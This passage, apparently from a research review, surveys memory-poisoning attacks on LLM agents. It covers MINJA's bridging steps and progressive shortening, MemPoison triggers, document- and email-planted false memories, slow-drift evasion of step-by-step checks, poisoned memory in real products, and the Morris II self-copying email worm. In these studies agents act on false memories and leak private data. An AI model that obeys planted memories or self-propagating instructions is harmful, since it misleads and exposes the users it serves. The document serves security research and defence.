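Chen and colleagues planted 20 records among the 23,000 stored experiences of a driving agent, 4 among the 10,000 Wikipedia passages of a question-answering agent, and 2 among the 700 records of EHRAgent, an agent that looks things up in health records. On average, 81.2% of triggered requests retrieved nothing but poisoned records. The abstract gives an attack success rate above 80%, which matches this retrieval figure. The harmful outcome itself, such as a collision, followed in 62.6% of cases. (The abstract also puts the poisoned share of the store below 0.1%, but 2 records in about 700 is 0.3%.)

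Even the 62.6% probably includes some failures that the attack didn't cause. One version of EHRAgent, running on Llama 3, produced the attacker's action in only 7.7% of the cases where it had retrieved poisoned records, yet Chen and colleagues counted a harmful outcome in 68.9% of cases. That version got only about a third of its requests right without an attack, so its own mistakes may account for part of the difference.

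The retrieval result is more convincing. With a single poisoned record in the store, 62% of requests containing the trigger retrieved it, and accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point on average. The attack's practical weakness is that few outsiders can write to a store directly, and someone must then make a request that contains the trigger.

### An attacker who only asks questions

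Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*, removed both requirements. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user of the agent who can neither edit its memory nor change what other people ask.

The attacker picks a victim term, such as patient A's number, and a target term, such as patient B's. When a doctor later asks for patient A's prescription, the attacker wants the agent to look up patient B's instead and present it as the answer.

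The attacker can't write false reasoning into the memory directly, because the memory stores only the agent's own exchanges. But the attacker writes the request in an exchange, and the agent bases its reasoning on that request. The attacker therefore has to ask a question that looks normal but leads the agent to produce the false reasoning itself.

*Bridging steps* make the false reasoning coherent. An agent has no reason to look up patient B when asked about patient A, and a record that jumped from one to the other would be a poor example to imitate. Each poisoned record therefore begins its reasoning with a claim that links the two, for example that the hospital now keeps A's data under B's number. An agent that imitates the record repeats this claim first, which makes looking up B the logical next step.

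To get the agent to record the link between patients A and B, the attacker adds an *indication prompt*, a few sentences that assert the link, to an ordinary question about A. The agent accepts the claim and answers with B's data, and the software stores the exchange. The record isn't much use to the attacker yet, because the stored request includes the added sentences. The doctor's question won't include them, so a search may rank the record below others.

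*Progressive shortening* solves this. The attacker repeats the question without the last part of the indication prompt. A search now returns the earlier exchange, and the agent imitates it and fills in the missing step by itself. After four or five cuts the prompt has gone, and the agent answers a plain question about patient A with patient B's data. The final record has the form

$$(q_v,\;[\,b_{v,t},\,R_{q_t}\,])$$

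where $q_v$ is an innocent question containing the victim term, $b_{v,t}$ the bridging steps, and $R_{q_t}$ the reasoning that would be correct for the same question about the target.

Some systems ask users whether an answer was satisfactory before storing it. This gives little protection because attackers rate their own poisoned exchanges.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on EHRAgent with two hospital databases, on a shopping agent, and on an agent that answers exam questions. They used nine pairs of victim and target terms in each setup. For each pair, they shuffled 15 attack questions among 50 harmless ones that didn't mention the victim term. For the exam agent, they used 10 attack questions and 30 harmless ones.

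| Agent and data | Model | Injection success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records, eICU | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping, Webshop | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping, Webshop | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions, MMLU | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Exam questions, MMLU | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The injection rate is the share of attack questions for which the agent ended up producing the false reasoning in reply to the intended form of the question. It averaged 98.2%. The attack rate is the share of later test questions, all containing the victim term, for which the agent's response included the false reasoning. It averaged 76.8%. Later papers often quote attack success above 70%, but only three of the six setups reached that.

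For the health and shopping agents, average performance on unrelated questions changed by less than two percentage points. On the exam questions, it fell by 10 points, which Dong and colleagues attribute to a shortage of good examples. The drops are identical for GPT-4 and GPT-4o on all nine pairs, so one row may be a copying error.

MINJA needs a memory that several people share. Against an OpenClaw agent with a private memory, the attacker would first have to pose as the victim. But shared memories are becoming more common in workplaces. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Tag, Anthropic's Slack agent for teams, which serves everyone in a channel and builds a memory of that channel.

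The attack on the shopping agent has the clearest beneficiary. A seller who diverted customers from a rival's product to their own would profit from each sale for as long as the shop's agent kept working, so the strategy would be both parasitic and adversarial. Swapping two patients' data is adversarial but not parasitic, unless the attacker has a continuing use for the errors.

A successful attack may also reinforce itself. EHRAgent and the exam agent stored every exchange, so a doctor who got the wrong patient's data would unknowingly add another poisoned record, this one containing a genuine request. The published rates don't isolate this effect. A correct answer would likewise add a correct record and make the next attack harder.

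One attack can also make another less effective. When a second attacker targeted EHRAgent after a first, the second attacker's success rate fell from 50% to 30% on one pair from MIMIC-III and from 86.7% to 70% on one pair from eICU. Dong and colleagues think the first attacker's records were taking up places in the search results.

### Five poisoned records in a hundred

An example with invented numbers shows why places in the search results matter so much. A hospital's store holds 100 records, 5 of them poisoned, and the agent retrieves 3 for each question. If the software picked records at random, the chance of getting at least one poisoned record would be

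$$1-\frac{\binom{95}{3}}{\binom{100}{3}}\approx 14\%$$

and the chance that all three were poisoned would be about 1 in 16,000.

But the software picks records by similarity. Suppose the attacker wrote all five poisoned records as plain questions about patient 17, and the 95 honest records concern other patients. A doctor asks which drugs patient 17 is taking. The poisoned records score 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.79, and the best honest record, a question about another patient's drugs, scores 0.86, so the agent's three examples are all poisoned. If the doctor asks about patient 30 instead, honest records about patient 30 score highest and the agent retrieves no poisoned ones. This makes the attack hard to notice from other patients' results.

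Now suppose the hospital adds 900 more records, none of which scores above 0.88 for similarity to the doctor's question. The poisoned share of the store falls to 0.5%, but the doctor still gets three poisoned examples. If the hospital had instead added two unpoisoned records about patient 17, with scores of 0.96 and 0.92, only one of the three examples would be poisoned.

| Honest records in the store | Poisoned share of the store | Poisoned examples among the three |
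|---|---|---|
| 95, none about patient 17 | 5% | 3 |
| 995, none about patient 17 | 0.5% | 3 |
| 97, two of them about patient 17 | 4.9% | 1 |

Retrieving more records doesn't necessarily help. With the two honest records in place, an agent that retrieved five examples would get three poisoned ones.

*MemoryGraft* (2025) reports the same imbalance in an experiment with a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. A small number of poisoned records made up a large fraction of what the agent retrieved for harmless tasks.

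Dong and colleagues' results show that honest records about other people can compete with poisoned ones. With three pairs from MIMIC-III, raising the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100 cut the attack success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%, although none of those questions mentioned the victim. Questions in MIMIC-III are short and similarly worded, so a question about one patient can look almost identical to a question about another. The same change had much less effect on eICU, where the rate fell from 95.6% to 88.9%, and on the shopping agent, where it barely changed.

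### When the store already knows the patient

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tried MINJA on a health-record agent whose memory store contained legitimate records about the victim. They used two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. There was one victim, one target and one test question, about the length of the victim's last stay in intensive care. They generated 50 indication prompts to vary the attack.

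In the basic version, the store started empty. The attacker asked two questions, the second with a shorter prompt than the first, and the researchers then asked the test question without any prompt. In the more realistic version, the store started with six honest records, four on general health questions and two about the victim.

Those six records cut the attack's success rate from 62% to about 7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero with Llama. Letting the attacker ask four questions instead of two made no significant difference.

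Retrieving more records partly restored the attack's success rate. When the agent retrieved five records instead of three, the attack succeeded 20% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 13% with Llama. With ten records, the rates were 38% and 27%.

Honest records can push poisoned ones out of the search results, and the result for ten records suggests that they also help when the search returns both kinds, since the model may still imitate the honest ones. After four attack questions, the store would have held about ten records, so the search would have returned all of them, poisoned and honest. GPT-4o-mini would then have seen the poisoned records every time, but the attack worked only 38% of the time, compared with 62% when the model saw only poisoned records.

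Sunil and colleagues also report injection success rates, but these aren't comparable with Dong and colleagues' 98.2%. For GPT-4o-mini, their explanation suggests that they counted how often the poisoned record reached the model's context, which depends on the search. For Llama, they seem to have counted how often the agent stored the record. Some of the percentages can't come from 50 trials (6.67%, for instance, is 1 in 15), so the number of trials probably varied.

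They also tested a weaker attack than the original. Their attacker never finished shortening the prompt, so every poisoned record still had extra sentences in its request. Their software ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Two questions that differ only in the patient's number are a few changes apart, while a leftover sentence of 80 characters adds about 80. Almost any short, legitimate question would have ranked above the poisoned ones. A fully shortened request would closely match the doctor's question, so a completed attack might do much better against the same six records.

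The study still changes how to read the earlier figures. Dong and colleagues' stores also contained honest records, but none about the victim. Their average of 76.8% therefore describes attacks on a patient or product about which the agent has few or no honest records, such as a newly admitted patient or a newly listed product. It does not describe attacks on a patient whom the staff ask about every day.

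Sunil and colleagues, who also tested two defences, argue that a real hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack this way. But a large store would be hard to attack only if it held enough questions resembling the doctor's, and we can't tell from six records about one patient how often that would be true.

### Memories that keep only selected facts

Some newer memory systems, including A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, use a language model to pick out what seems worth keeping and rewrite it, rather than storing whole exchanges. Wang and colleagues found that this disrupts the older attacks. The model may discard the trigger as noise, reword it, or store it in a separate record from the false claim. Rewriting can also break the chain of reasoning that MINJA depends on.

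Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on personal, medical and financial agents, each with 2,000 honest records. They adapted AgentPoison to work through conversation. It succeeded 43–72% of the time on a store that kept everything and 0–31% of the time on the three selective systems. MINJA succeeded 6–45% of the time on the store that kept everything and 1–26% of the time on the selective systems.

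The comparison is probably unfair to MINJA. By default, Wang and colleagues injected one poisoned record in a single turn, whereas Dong and colleagues asked 10 or 15 questions and shortened the prompt step by step. In Wang and colleagues' tests, MINJA also roughly halved two of the three agents' accuracy on ordinary questions when the store kept everything. Dong and colleagues saw no comparable drop, so the two versions of the attack must differ in some important way.

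MemPoison, Wang and colleagues' own attack, is designed for selective systems. It puts the trigger and the false claim in one statement and makes each depend on the other, so the memory system is more likely to keep them together. The trigger resembles a name, because models that rewrite text tend to copy names unchanged. As in AgentPoison, a computer search then adjusts the trigger so that texts containing it have embeddings close to each other and far from those of ordinary texts.

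MemPoison succeeded 77–95% of the time across the three selective systems. As in the hospital example, the size of the store made little difference. One poisoned record ranked first in the search for more than 95% of triggered questions as the number of unpoisoned records rose from 1,000 to 7,000. The attack still worked at least 90% of the time after 40 further rounds of harmless conversation, during which the software merged, updated or deleted memories.

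But MemPoison works only if the trigger appears in a later question, a requirement that MINJA had removed. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could base the trigger on a phrase the victim is likely to use, or hide it in a web page or document that the agent reads.

They also tried the attack on Hermes Agent, a popular open-source agent with a long-term memory, where the results depended heavily on the model. The attack succeeded every time with Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4, and 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude stored the poisoned record in only 20% of attempts. In a different test, where a separate memory system decided what to store and Claude only answered the questions, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training may help a model more when it decides what to store than when it uses what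 is already stored.

Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but their cases were too different to compare. The Hermes test used the same attack on both models, and Claude did clearly better, though the test covers only one kind of attack. It also doesn't show that a stranger could reach someone else's memory. The attacker entered a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference, then opened a new session and asked a question containing the trigger.

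*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack that needs only one interaction and no access to the memory store. The attacker combines text that the memory system will retrieve for a chosen topic with a command refined by automated search to produce the attacker's desired output. Tian and colleagues report that the attack works across several memory systems, survives later changes to the memory and does not affect answers to questions on other topics.

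All of these attacks put something false or hostile in at least one record, where a careful reader might find it, but *MemIncept*, another 2026 paper, spreads the effect over several records that each look harmless. *MemIncept* reports that harmless-looking records tend to be too weak to change an agent's behaviour on their own. The attack therefore uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a set of questions and keeps the best versions. One half of the search favours sets that together lead the agent to the attacker's outcome. The other favours questions close to those the victim is likely to ask, so that the agent will retrieve them.

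The paper reports that the attack succeeded at rates comparable to those of openly malicious records, and that both automated filters and human readers had difficulty spotting it. A check that examines records one at a time is poorly suited to catching it. But the records have to reach the model together, and an agent that retrieves only three examples can take in few of them. A few honest records about the victim might therefore disrupt this attack more than they would disrupt an attack that needs only one poisoned record.

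## False memories planted by web pages and documents

An attacker using MINJA has to query the agent directly. Strangers can't do this to an agent with a private memory, but owners often give their agents text that strangers wrote, such as a report to summarise or an inbox to sort. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) studies how such text can make an assistant store a false memory about its user.

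In an attack called sleeper memory poisoning, a document plants a false memory in an assistant. In one example, the assistant remembers that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain server. The memory has no effect until the user asks for an export, perhaps weeks later, in a conversation that no longer contains the document. The attacker can't see the memory and takes no part in the later conversation.

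### Getting a false memory stored

Pulipaka and colleagues wanted one wording that could plant any false memory from any document. One language model proposed wordings, and a second examined the failures and suggested reasons for them, such as the assistant having treated the text as untrusted. The first model then tried again. The researchers could also rephrase the false memory to resemble questions the user might later ask, so that a search would be more likely to find it.

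They tested the best wording on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory, with documents ranging from news articles to patents. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to change how the assistant talks or what it recommends, and in the other 200, what an agent does with its tools. An attempt counted as a success only if a language model judged that the stored memory kept the attacker's meaning.

When the model decided what to save, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the memories about behaviour and GPT-5.4 stored 99.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro stored between 88.6% and 96.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. Memories about tool use were harder to plant, and Claude stored only 6.5% of them. Every model's rate was lower when a separate program watched the conversation and chose what to save. GPT-5.5's rates fell to 75.0% for behaviour and 46.5% for tool use.

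A simpler attack worked on some models. A fake user review added to the document rarely worked on the GPT models and never on Claude, but it planted 62–79% of the behavioural memories in the other three models when the model itself saved them.

The software around a model accounts for part of these differences. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style used for Claude or Gemini. Claude still resisted most false memories about tool use under laxer setups, which suggests its training also helped.

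Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on the companies' own chat websites. The attacks worked in 24 of 25 cases on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. The researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded, so Claude's high result doesn't contradict its low rates above. The test shows that successful attacks carry over to real products, but not how often a new one would work.

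In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent false information to test agents by email and calendar invitation. The agents were office assistants that process incoming mail automatically, with a simulated week of work already in memory. In one scenario, an email says that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

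The agents stored about 98% of these attacks across five memory systems and four models. This high rate is weak evidence that the attacks were well designed, because most of these systems store nearly everything they receive. A useful assistant probably cannot avoid the problem altogether, since colleagues do change their addresses and the owner wants the agent to remember the new ones.

### Four routes into memory

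A command to remember something is one of several ways outside text can reach an agent's memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four write channels by what starts the writing and what determines the content.

The most direct method is an explicit instruction. For example, a web page contains text telling the agent to remember that its user prefers to skip two-factor authentication, a login check that requires a second proof of identity. The agent saves this as if the user had said it.

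Agents also save information without being asked, because their system prompts instruct them to keep whatever seems relevant. Suppose a network manual states that staff routinely re-enter their passwords at a web address that belongs to an attacker. The manual contains no command, but the agent saves the statement because it looks like useful company policy.

Compaction summarises a long conversation to save space. If a document repeats the claim that returning customers don't need two-factor authentication in several phrasings, the model may treat it as important and keep it in its summary. An attacker can also make the document long enough to trigger compaction while the claim is still in the context.

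Some agents turn completed tasks into reusable procedures, or skills. Dash and colleagues give the example of a file that describes a successful data pipeline setup, including a step that downloads settings from an attacker's server. The agent turns the description into a skill and repeats the download whenever it sets up a pipeline.

They divide the attacks on these channels into six classes. Two use explicit instructions, either plain commands or conditional ones that take effect when the user gives a common reply such as "yes". Two exploit the standing policy, using either a false fact or a false precedent, which is a made-up record of a past task. The last two are repetition before compaction and the poisoned skill.

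Dash and colleagues trace the attacks to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or tell which source a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, which are vague about what to save and include no instruction to treat outside sources differently during compaction. The other five are in the surrounding software. It mixes all sources in one context, saves entries without checking them, creates skills without checking them, and lets long outside text trigger compaction. In agents that refine their own skills, it also treats every run without an error as proof that each step was right, so a malicious step becomes more firmly established with use. The count is somewhat arbitrary, since Dash and colleagues describe the missing check on skills as structurally equivalent to the missing check on other entries.

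### What remains after each stage

The chance that an attack works from start to finish is the product of its chances at each stage:

$$P(\text{effect}) = P(\text{stored})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{stored})\times P(\text{acted on}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the later stages in new conversations, half related to the false memory and half unrelated. A separate language model chose which memories to retrieve. The table shows the product of their rates for related conversations, using the storage rates for models that save their own memories.

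| Model | Behaviour: stored × retrieved × acted on | Product | Tool use: stored × retrieved × acted on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% × 94% × 42% | 39% | 97.0% × 98% × 83% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% × 92% × 54% | 50% | 91.5% × 96% × 79% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% × 91% × 69% | 40% | 6.5% × 94% × 60% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% × 90% × 83% | 66% | 67.0% × 95% × 89% | 57% |
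| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% × 91% × 78% | 67% | 81.0% × 95% × 82% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% × 95% × 85% | 78% | 88.5% × 95% × 80% | 67% |

The products are only approximate. The storage rates come from 700 pairs and the later rates from a sample of 400, and the memories that are easiest to plant may not be the ones a model is most likely to act on. Pulipaka and colleagues' own end-to-end rates range from 41.0% to 73.9% for behaviour and from 3.0% to 66.0% for tool use. (The conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* gives 60–89% as the share of stored memories that led to the attacker's action. According to the full paper, it is the share of retrieved ones.)

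GPT-5.4 stored nearly every behavioural memory but acted on fewer than half of those it retrieved. Claude stored few memories about tool use but acted on 60% of those it was given. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with MemPoison, which Claude usually refused to store but mostly followed when another system had stored it.

The attacks rarely worked in unrelated conversations, with end-to-end success of at most 1% for behaviour and 5% for tool use. The software seldom retrieved the false memory, and the models seldom acted on it when it was retrieved. But some products put every saved memory into every conversation, as Pulipaka and colleagues say ChatGPT does. For GPT-5.4, removing the retrieval stage would raise the end-to-end success rate for tool use in unrelated conversations from about 2% to 14%.

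All these rates describe a single later conversation. A user who often returns to the same topic gives the memory many chances to work.

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 attacks on OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, both running on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Their "attack success rate" is the share of attempts in which the agent stored the false memory. Their "retrieval success rate" is the share of stored false memories that affected the agent's behaviour in a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that affected later behaviour.

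| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored × acted on | Product | Hermes: stored × acted on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 18.3% × 44.2% | 8% | 42.7% × 86.3% | 37% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% × 13.8% | 9% | 76.0% × 92.8% | 70% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.1% × 11.3% | 5% | 85.2% × 69.9% | 60% |
| False fact | 8.3% × 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% × 42.1% | 27% |
| False precedent | 31.7% × 11.7% | 4% | 73.3% × 35.5% | 26% |
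| Poisoned skill | not applicable | | 58.3% × 61.7% | 36% |

On average, about 5% of attempts worked on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Storage rates alone would be a poor guide to the danger, because OpenClaw stored conditional commands almost four times as often as plain ones, but the two worked about equally often.

Dash and colleagues explain that Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. The claim about OpenClaw doesn't quite match its documentation, in which MEMORY.md loads automatically in private sessions. The claim would make sense if the agents mostly saved the false memories in their daily logs.

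These rates may not carry over to deployed agents. For email, Slack and web pages, the benchmark put the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted data, a warning many real agents wouldn't get. Other models might also be more or less resistant than GPT-OSS-120B.

### The same poison in five memory systems

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent with different memory systems. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and worked through 155 series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. The researchers usually added the attacker's text once, to the result of a tool call in the first task, and let the agent continue.

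They count an insertion as successful if any recognisable part of the attacker's text is in memory after the poisoned task. This test is looser than that of Pulipaka and colleagues, who require the meaning to survive. The retrieval success rate is the share of all later tasks, including those in runs where nothing was stored, for which the memory system returns some of the text.

Two further metrics describe the agent's behaviour. Let $z_{j,t}$ be 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal in task $t$ of run $j$, and 0 otherwise. If the poison arrives in task $t_0$ and run $j$ has $T_j$ tasks, then over $n$ runs

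$$\text{BR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_{t>t_0}z_{j,t}\geq 1\Big]\qquad \text{BRT}=\frac{\sum_j\sum_{t>t_0}z_{j,t}}{\sum_j (T_j-t_0)}$$

Behavioural reach (BR) is the share of runs in which the attack works at least once after the poisoned task. Task-level reach (BRT) is the share of all later tasks in which the attack works. In the published results, BRT equals the retrieval rate multiplied by the share of retrievals that the agent acts on.

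Yang and colleagues also used a language model to improve the attacker's text for each memory system. The model received a description of the system, tried different texts on practice tasks and revised them based on the results. The table gives the rates before and after this optimisation for the 93 series that stayed within one kind of work.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on when retrieved | BRT | BR |
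|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% → 97.9% | 89.8% → 93.4% | 23.4% → 47.1% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 45.7% → 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% → 100% | 33.4% → 30.6% | 23.2% → 30.4% | 7.8% → 9.3% | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% → 95.7% | 64.9% → 72.2% | 23.6% → 64.1% | 15.3% → 46.3% | 16.7% → 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% → 77.42% | 56.7% → 71.7% | 13.9% → 29.3% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 14.5% → 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% → 98.9% | 86.2% → 92.8% | 23.7% → 32.1% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 38.7% → 66.7% |

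Mem0 stored the least, probably because it left out some of the attacker's text when selecting facts. Graphiti stored nearly everything but usually returned only short statements of how things are related, which often omitted the attacker's text. A-MEM searches notes on whole sessions, and Memora can follow links from a fact back to the original episode, so both retrieved the text for most later tasks.

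Letta keeps a core memory that is always in the context. Before optimisation, the attack worked in only 16.7% of runs but in 15.3% of all later tasks, so it probably affected almost every later task in the runs where it worked.

Optimisation raised Mem0's BRT by a factor of about 2.7. The attack improved mainly because the agent became 2.1 times as likely to act on what it retrieved. Retrieval contributed a factor of 1.3, which reflects the rise in Mem0's storage rate from 60.75% to 77.42%.

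When an agent acted on the attacker's text, the system could also save a record of that action, with the instruction copied into it. With optimised attacks on A-MEM, 63% of the tasks that retrieved any poisoned entry retrieved at least one of these copies. Deleting the original entry would therefore often not be enough to remove the attacker's text.

A long history of harmless conversation weakened the attacks. When Yang and colleagues gave some agents about 48 harmless sessions before a series of mixed tasks, the attack worked in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But with Memora, it still worked at least once in 45% of runs. In Sunil and colleagues' tests of MINJA, a few honest records also weakened the attack.

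Torres and colleagues also found that the way a system presents its memories to the model matters. ExpeL, which stores past action plans as examples, was the least likely to act on the false emails, at 28–63% depending on the model, compared with an average of about 60% across all five systems. Torres and colleagues suggest that models treat examples as less authoritative than facts. But ExpeL was the most vulnerable to ordinary prompt injection, which worked 92% of the time.

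### What single checks miss

Optimisation made some attacks less visible at first. The share of runs in which the agent obeyed the attacker during the poisoned task itself fell from 23.1% to 4.3% with Graphiti and from 21.0% to 9.7% with Mem0, but the effect on later tasks grew with both systems. A tester who watched only the poisoned session would have wrongly concluded that the attacks had become weaker.

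Researchers at the University of Calgary examined this delay in 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a sequence of steps by an agent with memory. One of the researchers describes the work in *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, published by Homeland Security News Wire. The team studied four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could pass evaluations that examined one step at a time, and their effects appeared only in later interactions.

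A backdoor attack passes because the agent behaves normally until the trigger appears. Slow drift passes because each change is small. Suppose an agent's memory says it may approve refunds of up to $100, and a check rejects any change to this limit of more than 10%. An attacker who raises the limit by 8% ten times brings it to

$$100\times 1.08^{10}\approx 216$$

dollars without ever failing the check. Comparing each new limit with the original $100 would have stopped the attacker at the second increase. The Calgary trajectories were simulations, so they show that such attacks can escape a step-by-step check, not how often anyone attempts them.

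Filters that look for prompt injection fail in a different way, often missing attacks that lack suspicious wording. Torres and colleagues tried PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find injected text, on two versions of their emails. It caught 85% of those that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. In Dash and colleagues' tests, the same method caught 84% of attacks with telltale wording or repetition and 43% of the rest. A false statement about a colleague's address can be worded exactly like a true one, so a filter that sees only the email cannot tell them apart.

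### Poisoned memory in real products

Researchers at Cisco found a way to poison the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and named it MemoryTrap. According to Cisco, the poisoned memory affected every project and session, survived a reboot and made the agent give its user insecure advice. Anthropic then removed "this capability from the system prompt" in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code. This probably means memory no longer enters the part of the context that the model treats as most authoritative.

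In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, one of the researchers writes that the attack began with a routine developer workflow. According to daily.dev's summary of a Dark Reading article, that workflow was installing a package from npm, a large public store of JavaScript code. Such packages can run a script once installed, and this package's script changed the agent's memory file.

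If that is right, the attacker was already running a program on the developer's machine and could have done other damage directly. Poisoning the memory gave the attacker a lasting effect that was hard to notice. The agent could recommend unsafe packages or write passwords into code, and the developer might pass the result on to colleagues. Idan Habler of Cisco, interviewed in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, warns that an agent's poisoned memory can also reach other users and the helper agents it starts.

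MemoryTrap was a demonstration by researchers, but businesses have also tried to plant memories. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, all meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The companies were in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products.

Many of the prompts were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for a summary of the page and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts added a paragraph of advertising. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that marketers promoted as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

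These prompts have an advantage over text hidden in a document because they arrive as the user's own message, so an assistant that distrusts web pages could still obey them. The user did click the button, but only to get a summary.

Microsoft compares the practice to adware. It is parasitic if it works, since the company gains visitors for as long as the person keeps using the assistant, while the person gets biased advice. It is also adversarial, because the button conceals the second request. The harm to the user may be slight when the company is a good source, but could be serious when the advice is medical or financial.

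The report is good evidence that companies tried this, but much weaker evidence that anyone was harmed. The count of 31 companies is probably low, since Microsoft looked only at links sent by email. Microsoft says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier reports of the behaviour in its own assistant, Copilot. Its stories of a ruined business, a misled parent, and a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on a poisoned recommendation are illustrations.

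There is even less evidence of criminal use. Dash and colleagues refer to real-world incidents involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, but security researchers staged both as demonstrations. Yang and colleagues cite TrapDoor, a 2026 campaign that spread a cryptocurrency stealer through 34 software packages, as a sign of the danger, but they don't explain what part agent memory played.

None of these studies identifies anyone who lost money or was otherwise harmed because of a planted memory. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because the victim would see only a bad recommendation or a misdirected email, long after closing the page that caused it.

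## Instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent

A planted memory usually harms only the owner of the agent that stored it, unless the agent repeats it to others. Ash did so when it shared the link to its constitution, though nobody had told it to. A self-propagating prompt includes an instruction to pass it on, so it spreads like a computer worm. Unlike the worm that Guan and colleagues built, the prompt carries no model of its own and relies on the models of the agents it reaches.

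### Two early experiments

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presented Morris II, a worm named after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. It targeted email assistants that keep all correspondence in a searchable store and consult the most relevant messages when writing a reply.

The attacker sends one email containing a jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its rules) and instructions to copy the whole text into the reply and add private details from other emails. The assistant stores the email. When somebody else writes to the same user, the assistant's search of its stored emails may return the hostile one, and the model then copies it into the reply. The recipient's assistant stores that reply, and the cycle starts again.

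The private details go to whoever the user was writing to, so the attacker never sees them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the aim would be to embarrass people. This version is therefore adversarial but not parasitic. The same method could carry advertising, though, and an attacker would then profit for as long as the assistants kept working.

In the first tests, with 50 emails from one researcher's account, the worm's success depended on how many emails the assistant retrieved. When Gemini Pro received 5 to 15 emails, the hostile one was among them 5–10% of the time, and the model copied it whenever it was included. With 35 or more emails, the hostile one was retrieved at least 65% of the time, but the model copied it in at most 30% of cases. The worm spread best between these ranges, reaching a new assistant once in every two to five emails.

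For a later version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues used a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. With 20 emails as context, the worm reached a new assistant about once in five emails when the assistant was answering a message or expanding a draft. When the search returned 70% of the store, it found the worm 77.1% of the time if the worm's email began with Wikipedia's description of Enron, and 19.5% of the time if it began with a generic greeting. An outsider could easily write the Wikipedia opening, knowing only the company's name.

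Cohen and colleagues also passed the worm along chains of 20 employees, placing it in the model's context each time instead of relying on the search. The model copied the worm and leaked private details in over 90% of cases up to the 11th hop. By the 20th, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%.

The conference version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), renames the attack RAGworm and reports that each infected assistant infects 20 others within one to three days. At the earlier rate of one infection per five emails, that would take about 100 emails to people whose assistants were not yet infected, and few people write that many in three days. For the worm to spread, a user who read the drafts would also have to overlook a block of strange instructions and a list of private details, so it is a greater danger to assistants that reply automatically.

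*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeats the attack with Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, and reports that it still worked, so the attack was not limited to one generation of models.

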